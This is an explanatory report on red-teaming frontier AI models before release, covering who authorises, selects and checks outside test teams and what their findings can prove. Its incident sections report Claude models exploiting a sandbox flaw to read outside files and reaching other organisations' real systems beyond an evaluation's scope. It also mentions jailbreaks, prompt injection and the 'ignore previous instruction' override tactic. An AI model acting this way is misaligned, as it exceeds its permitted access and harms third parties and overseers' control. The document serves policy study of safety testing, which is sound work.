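# Government-authorised expert red-teaming of AI models before release, and who selects and checks the teams

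## What red-teaming is, and four ways a government can authorise it

Red-teaming is the practice of having skilled people attack a system, with permission, to find failures its makers missed. Soldiers and computer-security specialists did it for decades before anybody tried it on AI. AI companies now do it before they release a new model, using both their own staff and outsiders. Some governments now send their own testers, and some have passed or proposed laws on who may test a model and when.

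A red team is the group that attacks a model to test it, and an outside team is a red team whose members do not work for the model's developer. Most of the concern is about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Developers fit these with safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or acting harmfully. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests and using a separate program to screen what users type. Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, which is a report that describes the tests and their results.

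Government-authorised testing involves three parties. The developer builds the model and controls access to it. The outside team attacks the model. The authority is the public body that permits, commissions, licenses or requires the testing. Much red-teaming happens without an authority.

The AI community uses the term "red teaming" loosely. This was one of the main conclusions of a workshop that informed British policy, which Hicks, Guest and colleagues (2023) summarised in *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks*. People interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) also described the practice differently. Practitioners at firms that sell the service described simulated attacks aimed at technical flaws, while another interviewee compared red teams to security guards who keep harmful information from getting out. Laws need a more precise definition, so it helps to see how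 red-teaming differs from similar practices in a single case.

### One model and one danger

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026. Before the release, an outside team of biosecurity specialists tested whether the model might help somebody make a biological weapon. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the tests.

All of their work counts as evaluation, the broad term for any structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, whether adversarial or not. Some of it was benchmarking, which uses a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring so that testers can compare one model with another. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on a benchmark of biology that only a handful of specialists know, about nine percentage points above OpenAI's previous flagship. It also outscored every human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge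 benchmarks.

Those scores show that the model knows a great deal of biology, but not whether a malicious person could get that knowledge out of it or what that person could then do in a laboratory. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on their experience at Microsoft, points out that benchmarks also cover only the harms people have already thought of. When a model gains a new ability, there may be no test for the harm that comes with it.

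For the red-teaming, SecureBio's own virologists, molecular biologists and bioinformaticians asked the model open-ended questions. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hazardous queries and also supplied a version of the model without trained refusals. The specialists found that the model gave experts meaningful help with work that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Without the filters, its answers occasionally included potentially hazardous material, such as analysis of the pandemic potential of viral mutations. The model still needed a human to supply judgement and perspective. OpenAI could not have learned any of this from a benchmark score. But the results depend on who asked the questions and what they thought to ask, so another group of experts might have reported different findings.

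SecureBio then tested the safeguards, after OpenAI had given the model to a limited set of trusted organisations. On a fixed set of prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. It answered 99% of the safe ones correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the wider launch on 9 July, called the safeguards the company's most robust yet. Both can be true, since SecureBio compared the model with its rivals and OpenAI compared it with its predecessors. OpenAI also argues that severe harm requires a series of successful steps, with barriers throughout, so a missed refusal falls well short of producing a weapon. Still, a reader of the system card's summary alone would not have guessed that the refusal rate was 66%.

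In a bug bounty, the developer pays only for success. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method of defeating the safeguards across a whole set of biology questions. Applicants go through selection and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The terms can be narrow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), for the preceding model, asked for one prompt that would get five set questions answered from a clean chat, in one product, without triggering moderation. A winning entry proves that a universal jailbreak exists. An attacker who needs twenty messages, or who wants a different question answered, falls outside the challenge and could receive at most a smaller, discretionary award.

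An audit checks a developer or model against a stated standard and ends in a signed opinion. Here the obvious standard would be OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, under which it treated GPT-5.6 Sol as "High" in biological and chemical risk. An auditor would check whether OpenAI ran the tests and installed the safeguards the framework requires at that level. The auditor could sign a clean opinion without asking the model anything about viruses or considering whether the framework's requirements are strict enough.

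In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) want outside testers to behave more like scientists than auditors, exploring a system instead of comparing it with best practice. This is partly because companies can game a fixed procedure, as Volkswagen did by designing cars that met emissions standards only while regulators were testing them.

### From war games to chatbots

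The "red" in red-teaming comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with a red team playing the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computing by having independent evaluators simulate attacks on classified systems. In the 1990s, companies hired "tiger teams" of experts to do much the same.

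In computer security, permission is also part of the definition of a red team, and it distinguishes the team from intruders. WTOP's *Red teaming, the Cold War-era tactic now used to test cybersecurity defenses* (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a red team as a group authorised to simulate attacks on an organisation's systems.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested applying red-teaming to AI, and Microsoft set up its AI red team in the same year. The team first tested for conventional security holes and for attacks that fool image classifiers and similar systems. It later began testing for harmful content and testing AI agents that act on a user's behalf. By October 2024, Bullwinkel and colleagues on the team had red-teamed more than 100 products.

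Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming has lost part of the military practice it came from. Military red teams questioned a plan before anyone committed to it, whereas AI red teams mostly probe a model that a company has already built. The criticism has some force against any scheme that tests models just before release, because by then the developer has spent the money and wants to launch.

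The practice reached the wider public in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Leading AI companies supplied their models, and three organisations (AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence) ran the event with their partners. Mislove, writing as a White House official in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), said that the government had announced the event and helped design the challenges. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models, according to the organisers' summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

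When the results came out the following April, Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) reported that the attackers had succeeded in 2,702 conversations, or 15.5%. Role-play and storytelling worked well. Telling a model to ignore its previous instruction failed in all 580 attempts.

The 15.5% figure needs caution because it counts some faults that were hardly dangerous, such as a model stating Florida's economic output for the year 2500. It also cannot rank developers. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete products with extra layers of protection, and the data did not label which company's model had produced which answer. The event showed that large numbers of people could find faults quickly, but it did not test expert red-teaming for weapons risks. The full results took eight months to appear. The 2024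 edition was more procedural, and participants worked on reporting flaws in a single model, as CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes.

Two months after the Las Vegas event, on 30 October 2023, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order officially defined AI red-teaming as structured testing to find "flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often under controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation. It directed NIST to write guidelines for such tests. It also directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national defence, to make companies report on their most powerful models.

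Until the department set other conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report the results of their red-team tests and what they had done in response. Until NIST issued guidance, the order itself listed the subjects to cover: help for non-state actors with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of AI to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

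In that interim period the duty covered "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a company that had never tested whether its model could help with bioweapons had no such results to report. The reporting provisions did not say who should do the testing, and they gave officials no power to block a model's release. A year later, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) stated that developers had notified the Commerce Department of their red-team results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), along with 77 other orders and memoranda.

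### Four meanings of "authorise"

In ordinary computer security, the network owner's permission is enough to authorise red-teaming. A government can authorise the red-teaming of an AI model in four ways.

A government may permit a test that would otherwise be a crime. The developer's consent is not always enough, because some outputs are illegal for anyone to create. To find out whether an image model will produce child sexual abuse material, a tester has to try to make it do so, and succeeding can be an offence. Britain has passed legislation to allow such permission. Permission removes a legal risk for the tester, but it does not by itself require a developer to hand over a model, and it does not fund the work.

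A government may commission testing on its behalf. In November 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, organised a red-teaming challenge with Humane Intelligence. According to the University of Tokyo's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2024), the purpose was to look for harmful content specific to particular cultures, since most red-teaming had a Western focus. A government can also use its own staff. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists biology evaluations by CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, alongside SecureBio's. CAISI does such work by agreement with developers. An agency needs no power over release to arrange either kind of testing.

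A government may designate certain teams as qualified. California's law does this for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a government recognises as fit to assess AI models or developers. Buyers and the public can then see whom the state considers competent. A state could publish a list of designated teams without requiring developers to hire from it, or to hire any team at all.

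A government can also require testing before release. In 2024 a US non-profit corporation proposed a limited version of this, under which independent parties would have to red-team any high-risk AI system before a federal agency acquired it (ExecutiveGov, 2024). Under such a rule the government need not run the tests, pay for them or keep a list of approved teams, though without a list somebody still has to decide who counts as independent. The proposal would also bind only sellers to the government, so a developer could release the same system to everyone else untested.

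A duty to test is weaker than an approval gate, which bars a model's release until an authority agrees. The revoked US order was weaker than both because it required only disclosure of results. Governments can also make requests, which a company may find hard to refuse but which are not among the four kinds of authorisation. For example, OpenAI began the release of GPT-5.6 with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request.

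People disagree about whether governments should require red-teaming at all. Participants in a workshop summarised by Hicks and colleagues opposed centring a legal mandate on any one method, because they saw red-teaming as a tool and not a system of governance. They thought it was useful for known risks but poor at finding unknown ones, and they preferred mandates that cover a developer's whole approach to risk. This is a reason for a law to require other measures as well, but a weaker reason to leave red-teaming out, particularly for a risk as well known as biological weapons.

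### Five questions for any scheme

In the GPT-5.6 case OpenAI decided what SecureBio could use, and it offered advice on drawing out the model's full abilities, while SecureBio kept control of its methods. Such details matter a good deal. A developer that selects and pays its testers can press them for friendly treatment, Anderljung and colleagues argue, and whoever controls access has a veto in practice over the whole exercise. Bringing in a government moves some of these decisions to other hands, and a scheme has to say whose:

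1. Who permits the test, where running it would otherwise break the law?
2. Who decides that a team is qualified, and on what evidence?
3. Who picks the team for a particular model, and who pays it?
4. What may the team see: only the finished product, or also versions with the safeguards removed, like the one OpenAI gave SecureBio?
5. Who checks the red team's own work, given that a team may report no danger because it looked in the wrong place?

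## How AI developers run red teams today

Developers currently make most of the decisions about red-teaming themselves. They choose which dangers to test for, find the testers, decide what the testers may use, and publish the main account of the results. Two companies have described this work in detail. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad et al., 2025) covers the company's use of outside experts, which goes back to the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. The paper on 100 products by Bullwinkel and colleagues covers Microsoft's in-house team. Both papers date from early 2025, and their material on automated attacks is probably the most outdated. The order of the work has changed less, and system cards from 2026 show many of the same steps.

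### A campaign from start to finish

A campaign starts with a list of things that might go wrong. OpenAI's staff base theirs on what they expect the new model to be able to do, problems with earlier models and how people are likely to use it. Microsoft's team breaks each threat into the system under attack, the actor, their techniques, the weakness these exploit and the resulting harm. The actor need not be hostile. A team that considers only criminals will miss cases where a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to an ordinary message from someone in distress.

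Developers usually test for a short list of the gravest harms. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and harmful manipulation. Google also takes an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend.

The list determines whom the developer needs to recruit. Ahmad and colleagues treat the team's make-up as one of the main design decisions, along with the access and guidance that testers receive. A virologist and a fraud investigator will test the same model in quite different ways, so a developer that recruits only one of them is likely to miss problems the other would have found.

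The developer then gives the team a version of the model, usually through an API, a connection that lets the testers' own programs send it requests. This may be a snapshot, an intermediate version produced during training. An early snapshot leaves more time for repairs but may behave differently from the released model. Anthropic launched a new pair of Claude models on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested an early snapshot, and its observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the launch.

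Some testers also get a version without safeguards, as SecureBio did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes outside evaluators testing versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. Testers can use the version without safeguards to measure what the model can do and the finished version to check whether the safeguards hold.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that real attackers mostly use simple manual techniques, because these tend to work. They rarely use a method common in academic research, which is to compute an input that will fool a model from the model's internal mathematics. Real attackers also target whole products and not just the model inside, since the weak point may be in the ordinary software around it. In one case that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, the flaw was an outdated component in a video-processing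 application, which a conventional security tester might have found without knowing anything about AI.

Some expert tests give people a timed task to do with the model's help instead of asking them to attack it. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave participants access to the model and had them work on one of two scenarios, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. Thirteen of the 16 people in the first scenario and 14 of the 16 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model was poor at judging which ideas were new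 and which technical details mattered.

Those figures are less reliable than they look, because the participants were guessing how they would have done without a tool they had just used, and the graders were estimating too. The teams also reported operational problems with the products and tools around the model, which may have lowered their scores. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major system cards, agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the next biological threshold, but he was not convinced that this method would give advance warning of a model that had.

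Testers write up what they find. At OpenAI, a typical record contains the prompt and the output, the type of harm and a rating of how serious it is. The rating matters because a large campaign turns up many trivial faults, and somebody has to decide which faults should delay a launch. Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which does not rule out less severe ones. An outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off computer environment where the test takes place, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident as low severity. Another organisation might have rated it differently, but the usual process does not require the developer to seek an outside rating.

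Developers can fix the weaknesses a red team finds by retraining the model, adding or adjusting a classifier (a separate program that screens requests and answers), or treating some accounts more strictly. OpenAI did several of these things for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that look risky. OpenAI chose the test questions, so the 91.5% figure cannot be compared with SecureBio's refusal rates in biology.

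Developers then retest the model. OpenAI runs regression tests, which replay jailbreaks from earlier rounds to see whether they still work. A model can pass these tests and still be vulnerable to a slightly different attack, so OpenAI also ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. Microsoft's team calls alternating between testing and fixing a break-fix cycle, and expects to repeat it several times for one product.

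Developers continue to test and fix models after release, sometimes under pressure. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 with a system card that covered internal and external red-teaming of the cyber safeguards. A jailbreak technique for Fable 5 then prompted the US government to impose export controls. When the models returned, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". Either the testers had missed the technique in the spring or nobody had thought it serious enough to fix.

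Last, the developer publishes its system card. Outside testers may contribute a passage, which the developer can sometimes edit. METR drafted its summary on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR signed off the final version. Developers also reuse red-teaming findings as test material. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor on difficult requests, taken partly from human red-teaming and partly from real use, and found that Astra gave fewer unsafe answers and refused fewer harmless requests.

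### Who does the attacking

In-house staff get the most time to test a model. They can start with the earliest snapshots, they know how the safeguards work, and they can test again whenever a colleague changes something. Anthropic ran the majority of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. Employees are best at finding weaknesses that take weeks of working with a model to discover. They are less likely to question assumptions that all their colleagues share, and they work for a company that wants to release the model.

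Developers contract specialists mainly to recognise dangerous answers. A layperson who gets several pages of virology out of a model cannot tell whether the method would work, and may report nonsense as a dangerous result or miss the one sentence that matters. The problem grows as models improve. Ahmad and colleagues warned in 2025 that people would need more and more knowledge to judge a model's answers correctly. By the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was outscoring every human expert on SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks, so very few people may already be qualified to judge its answers to some questions.

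Developers also keep standing networks of red-teamers. OpenAI set one up in 2023, with members from many professions and countries, so that it doesn't have to recruit from scratch for each project. Such a network helps find harms that depend on a language, a legal system or a local prejudice, which staff in a San Francisco office could easily miss. Anthropic recruits crowd workers through data-work platforms for some of its adversarial testing. They can try many ordinary attacks, but they are not suited to specialist tasks such as assessing a recipe for a nerve agent.

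Paid bounties reach people the developer would not have thought to invite. They work well for narrow questions with clear answers, as in OpenAI's biology bounties, but poorly for open-ended exploration, because contestants look for whatever wins the prize.

An automated attacker is a program, often another language model, that writes an attack, reads the reply and tries again. It can run thousands of variations overnight, so it is well suited to measuring how often a known weakness appears and checking whether a fix has worked. Microsoft's team built an open-source tool for this called PyRIT. In early 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues still thought people were essential for tests involving specialist subjects, other cultures or emotional harm. Automated attackers have improved much since then, and the division of work between people and programs has surely shifted, but people still have to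 define what counts as harm.

Developers can miss incidents when they search their own test transcripts. Anthropic ran an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the real internet during cyber tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Staff came across that set in August while assembling material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found no other case as serious.

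### Limits and hazards

Ahmad and colleagues list several limits to OpenAI's own method. A campaign tests one version of a model at one moment, and its conclusions may not hold after the next update. The work takes a lot of time and money. Producing violent or abusive material all day can harm testers. A careful record of a successful attack is also dangerous, because anyone who obtains it can repeat the attack. This risk limits what developers can publish, and it gives those with embarrassing results an acceptable reason to withhold them.

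Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft do not expect anyone to finish securing an AI system. They aim to make a successful attack take more money and effort than it is worth to the attacker. This works better against fraudsters, who weigh the effort against the profit, than against a group intent on mass murder, which would give up almost anything to succeed.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed recent cases and the research literature and found little agreement about what AI red-teaming involves or what role it can play in regulation. They accept that companies may use it effectively in private, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater". They also offer a bank of questions for anyone planning an exercise. Their criticism, now almost three years old, applies more to a system card that mentions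 "external red-teaming" without further detail than to one that names the testers and describes their access.

Testing can also cause harm outside the laboratory. Anthropic had four such incidents, all in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. The partner told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected, and the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models were running without the released product's cyber safeguards, which is standard for such tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has also reported an incident of its own from cyber tests of Mythos 5.

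A poor outside team can cause harm as well as miss dangers. The team's ability to build a secure test environment matters more when the model is more capable and has fewer safeguards during the test. Building that environment takes different skills from finding jailbreaks.

In its card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how its models behaved in cyber evaluations.

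### Outside testing of the 2026 models

METR's work for Anthropic is the best-documented series of outside tests this year. METR tests whether a model could automate AI research and development, which might make progress too fast for anyone to supervise. This is more evaluation than red-teaming, because METR mostly measures what the model can do and does not try to break its safeguards. It still gives a good idea of how much time and access a respected outside team can expect.

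In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities through testing alone. From all the evidence, it judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks.

By September the emphasis had shifted from testing towards information from the developer. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on background trends and information from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR supplemented this with its own tests over ten business days. Three weeks later, METR (2026) had another ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. The shift makes sense if tests can no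 longer measure the limits of a model's abilities, since the developer's staff see how the model performs in daily work. However, the independent opinion then rests partly on evidence that the company selected.

| Model | Outside team and risk | Access and time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | METR: automation of AI research | API access; 38 hard software tasks and an open-ended research task; a little information from Anthropic | Public summary; no upper limit on abilities from the tests alone |
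| GPT-5.6 Sol (summer 2026) | SecureBio: biological weapons | Filters off, plus a version without trained refusals; later, the model with its safeguards | Public report; 66% refusal of high-risk prompts |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR: automation of AI research | API access with the model's reasoning visible, for 10 business days; benchmark scores, questionnaire, interview | Summary in the system card; findings consistent with Anthropic's "low" risk rating |
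| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR: automation of AI research | API access for 10 business days; five tasks | Summary in the system card; no check on compliance with Anthropic's own thresholds |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | METR: automation of AI research | API access to an early snapshot; questionnaire, interview | Summary in the system card; "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on verifiable tasks |

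METR did this work for Anthropic without payment, at least for the three later models. Its conclusions were narrow by design. For Opus 5.5, it assessed whether AI was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic, but did not try to verify whether the company had complied with the thresholds in its own policies. A reader who sees METR's name in the card could easily assume it had verified compliance.

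The Mythos 5.2 summary was also out of date by the time it appeared. Between testing the snapshot and the launch, METR finished a separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic using much more internal information, and it refers readers to that assessment for its broader view. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated the acceleration there at about 1.9 times, and potentially as much as three. He thinks Anthropic should have treated the model as crossing one of its thresholds for autonomy, which Anthropic did not do. They disagree about what the threshold means, and more testing would not settle that.

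Other outsiders also tested the Claude models. The alignment chapter of the 5.2 card presents AISI's findings separately, and the 5.1 card has sections on outside tests of the cyber safeguards and on outside attempts at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic says such input contributes to both its risk ratings and its decision to launch, but outsiders can't easily tell how much. The visible changes of 2026, the new classifier for Fable 5 and the higher risk rating, both followed a public failure.

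OpenAI describes external red-teaming of GPT-6 Astra as part of a continuing programme of testing and repair, and reports the results mainly as improvements over the previous model. After Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, a commenter on Mowshowitz's newsletter objected that the company had not named the outside institutions that tested the model. The commenter suggested that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts on the day of release and publish a careful report later. Without names, outsiders cannot find out whether the testers were competent or ask them whether the company described their work fairly.

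### What developers have promised to do

A developer's system card describes what it did for one model, while its safety framework commits it to a way of managing severe risks from later models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks for the research organisation SaferAI, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, for no mention, to 100%.

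Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, Google DeepMind at 20%, Microsoft and Amazon at 18%, and xAI at 16%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from firms not making commitments that a competitor has already made.

Red-teaming was among the weakest areas. All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% for committing to open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for kinds of danger that no one has yet identified. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it may test for "emerging risks", but none described a process for finding them. No company scored above 10% for using red-team findings to update its analysis of how harm might occur.

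These scores measure the search for unknown risks, so a company could do badly on them even if it hires excellent outside teams to test for known ones. On independent scrutiny more generally, seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for a promise of outside auditing, but they acknowledge that a company could earn it and then choose auditors who lack the expertise or independence to be useful.

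The rating has other weaknesses. It covers documents rather than conduct, so Anthropic got no credit for the open-ended red-teaming it had described in a 2022 research paper. It used Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which finished third. The criteria are deliberately demanding for such a young industry, so the low totals matter less than the specific gaps.

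Companies' freedom to decide when to involve outsiders is the gap that most affects outside red-teaming. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for involving external parties "where required or appropriate". Under such wording, a developer could commission thorough outside tests of one model and none of the next without breaking its commitment. Firmer wording does not guarantee much either. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card.

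## What a red team's findings can and cannot prove

Suppose a developer keeps all its promises about outside testing. It hires good experts, gives them proper access and prints their conclusion in the system card: they found no serious gap. Most readers will infer that the model is safe to release. That inference depends on five premises:

1. If the model had a serious gap, the team would probably have found it.
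2. The attacks the team tried resemble the ones people will try after release.
3. The released model is the one the team tested.
4. The model behaved in the test as it will behave in use.
5. Any gaps that remain are rare or mild enough to accept.

If each premise had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be 59%. In practice they are not independent, because a careful team with plenty of time makes several of them more likely to be true. The fifth is partly a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, which testing alone cannot settle. The other four are factual, and there is evidence on each.

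### One success and many failures

A working attack proves that a model has a weakness, and anyone with the same access can repeat the attack to confirm it. The attack does not show how often real users would run into the problem.

In AISI's July 2026 cyber test, for example, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and took actions that affected real people and organisations. This proves that the model can behave this way. But if every run carried the same 21% risk and AISI had stopped after ten, it would have had about a one in ten chance of seeing no such behaviour.

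How much a clean result proves depends on how likely the team was to find a real flaw. Researchers can measure that likelihood by testing attackers on targets with known flaws. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) did this over 400 runs, and the most reliable automated attacker fully succeeded in 85% of its attempts. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) set a harder task, in which three models each made 18 attempts to find six known software bugs. GPT-5.5 found the right bug five times, Claude Opus 4.7 once and Kimi K2 never. Kimi K2 still reported 21 candidate bugs, so a long list of findings does not show that a tester found the one that mattered.

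Suppose there is a 50% chance of a serious gap before testing. If the team finds such gaps 85% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance to 0.5 × 0.15 ÷ (0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5), or 13%. If the team finds them once in 18 attempts, a clean report from a single attempt lowers it only to 49%. The same calculation would work for a team of virologists, but it would need their own detection rate, because both experiments involved ordinary software flaws and models that are no longer the latest.

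### What 300 clean trials show

When a red team runs many similar trials and none ends in failure, a simple formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate. Let p be the chance that a single trial ends in failure, meaning that the model does the harmful thing. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n are free of failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

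Even after 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses of the same kind. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but 300 trials cannot show that. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure. By the same rule, telling a model to ignore its previous instruction, which never worked in 580 attempts at DEF CON, could still have a success rate of about one in 200.

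The trials also have to be independent, and red-team trials often aren't. If a tester rewords ten ideas 30 times each, and all the rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the 300 trials count as only ten, and the upper bound rises to about 26%.

### Attackers choose their inputs

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of what the model will face. A red team can't make that assumption, because attackers look for whatever works and then use it repeatedly.

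Suppose one prompt in a million defeats a model's safeguards. A random sample of 300 prompts would miss it 99.97% of the time, and ordinary users would almost never type it. But an attacker who found it on a forum would succeed every time, so the average failure rate doesn't measure the risk from attackers.

Attackers also learn from each refusal. *CART* (2026) compared an automated attacker that adapts its prompts to the model's replies with one that replays a stored set. The adaptive attacker usually caused more failures and more serious ones, especially in DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM models, while Claude held up comparatively well. A refusal rate on fixed prompts, such as the 66% that SecureBio measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, may therefore overstate how well a model resists adaptive attacks, and by more for some models than for others.

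Red-team results are also limited as evidence for comparing companies. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites a study by Chouldechova and colleagues, who concluded that attack success rates rarely meet the conditions for a valid comparison between systems.

Red-team results can also overstate the risk. Red-teamers write more hostile prompts than most customers do, so a model that fails on 1% of their prompts could cause very little trouble in everyday use.

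The effort an attack takes is a better measure of security against a deliberate attacker. The British government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reported that AISI's red-teamers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. A red team can support the modest claim that a skilled team needed several hours, but not the claim that a model is secure.

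### Estimating what two teams both missed

One team's list of findings doesn't show how many gaps it missed. If two teams work separately, the overlap between their lists allows an estimate. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark and release the animals they catch, then check how many in a second catch are marked. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with an early use in software inspection, treating the defects each inspector found as one catch.

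Suppose team A finds 30 gaps in a model, team B finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. Team B found 12 of team A's 30, or 40%. If team B is equally good at finding the gaps team A missed, its 20 findings are 40% of all the gaps, which makes the total 50 (30 × 20 ÷ 12). The teams found 38 different gaps between them, so about 12 remain that neither found.

A version corrected for small numbers, (31 × 21) ÷ 13 − 1, gives 49. The standard error is about six, so these lists are consistent with anything from almost no unseen gaps to about 23. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) sets a minimum of four inspectors for a usable estimate, and most developers hire fewer outside teams than that for one kind of danger.

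The result depends heavily on the overlap:

| Findings on both lists | Different gaps found | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | 100 | 56 |
| 12 | 38 | 50 | 12 |
| 18 | 32 | 33 | 1 |

Similar teams share more findings, which makes the estimated total too low. Two groups of virologists who trained in the same laboratories and read the same jailbreak forums will try many of the same things. If they share 18 findings, the formula gives a total close to the number they have already found, even though they may only have looked in the same places.

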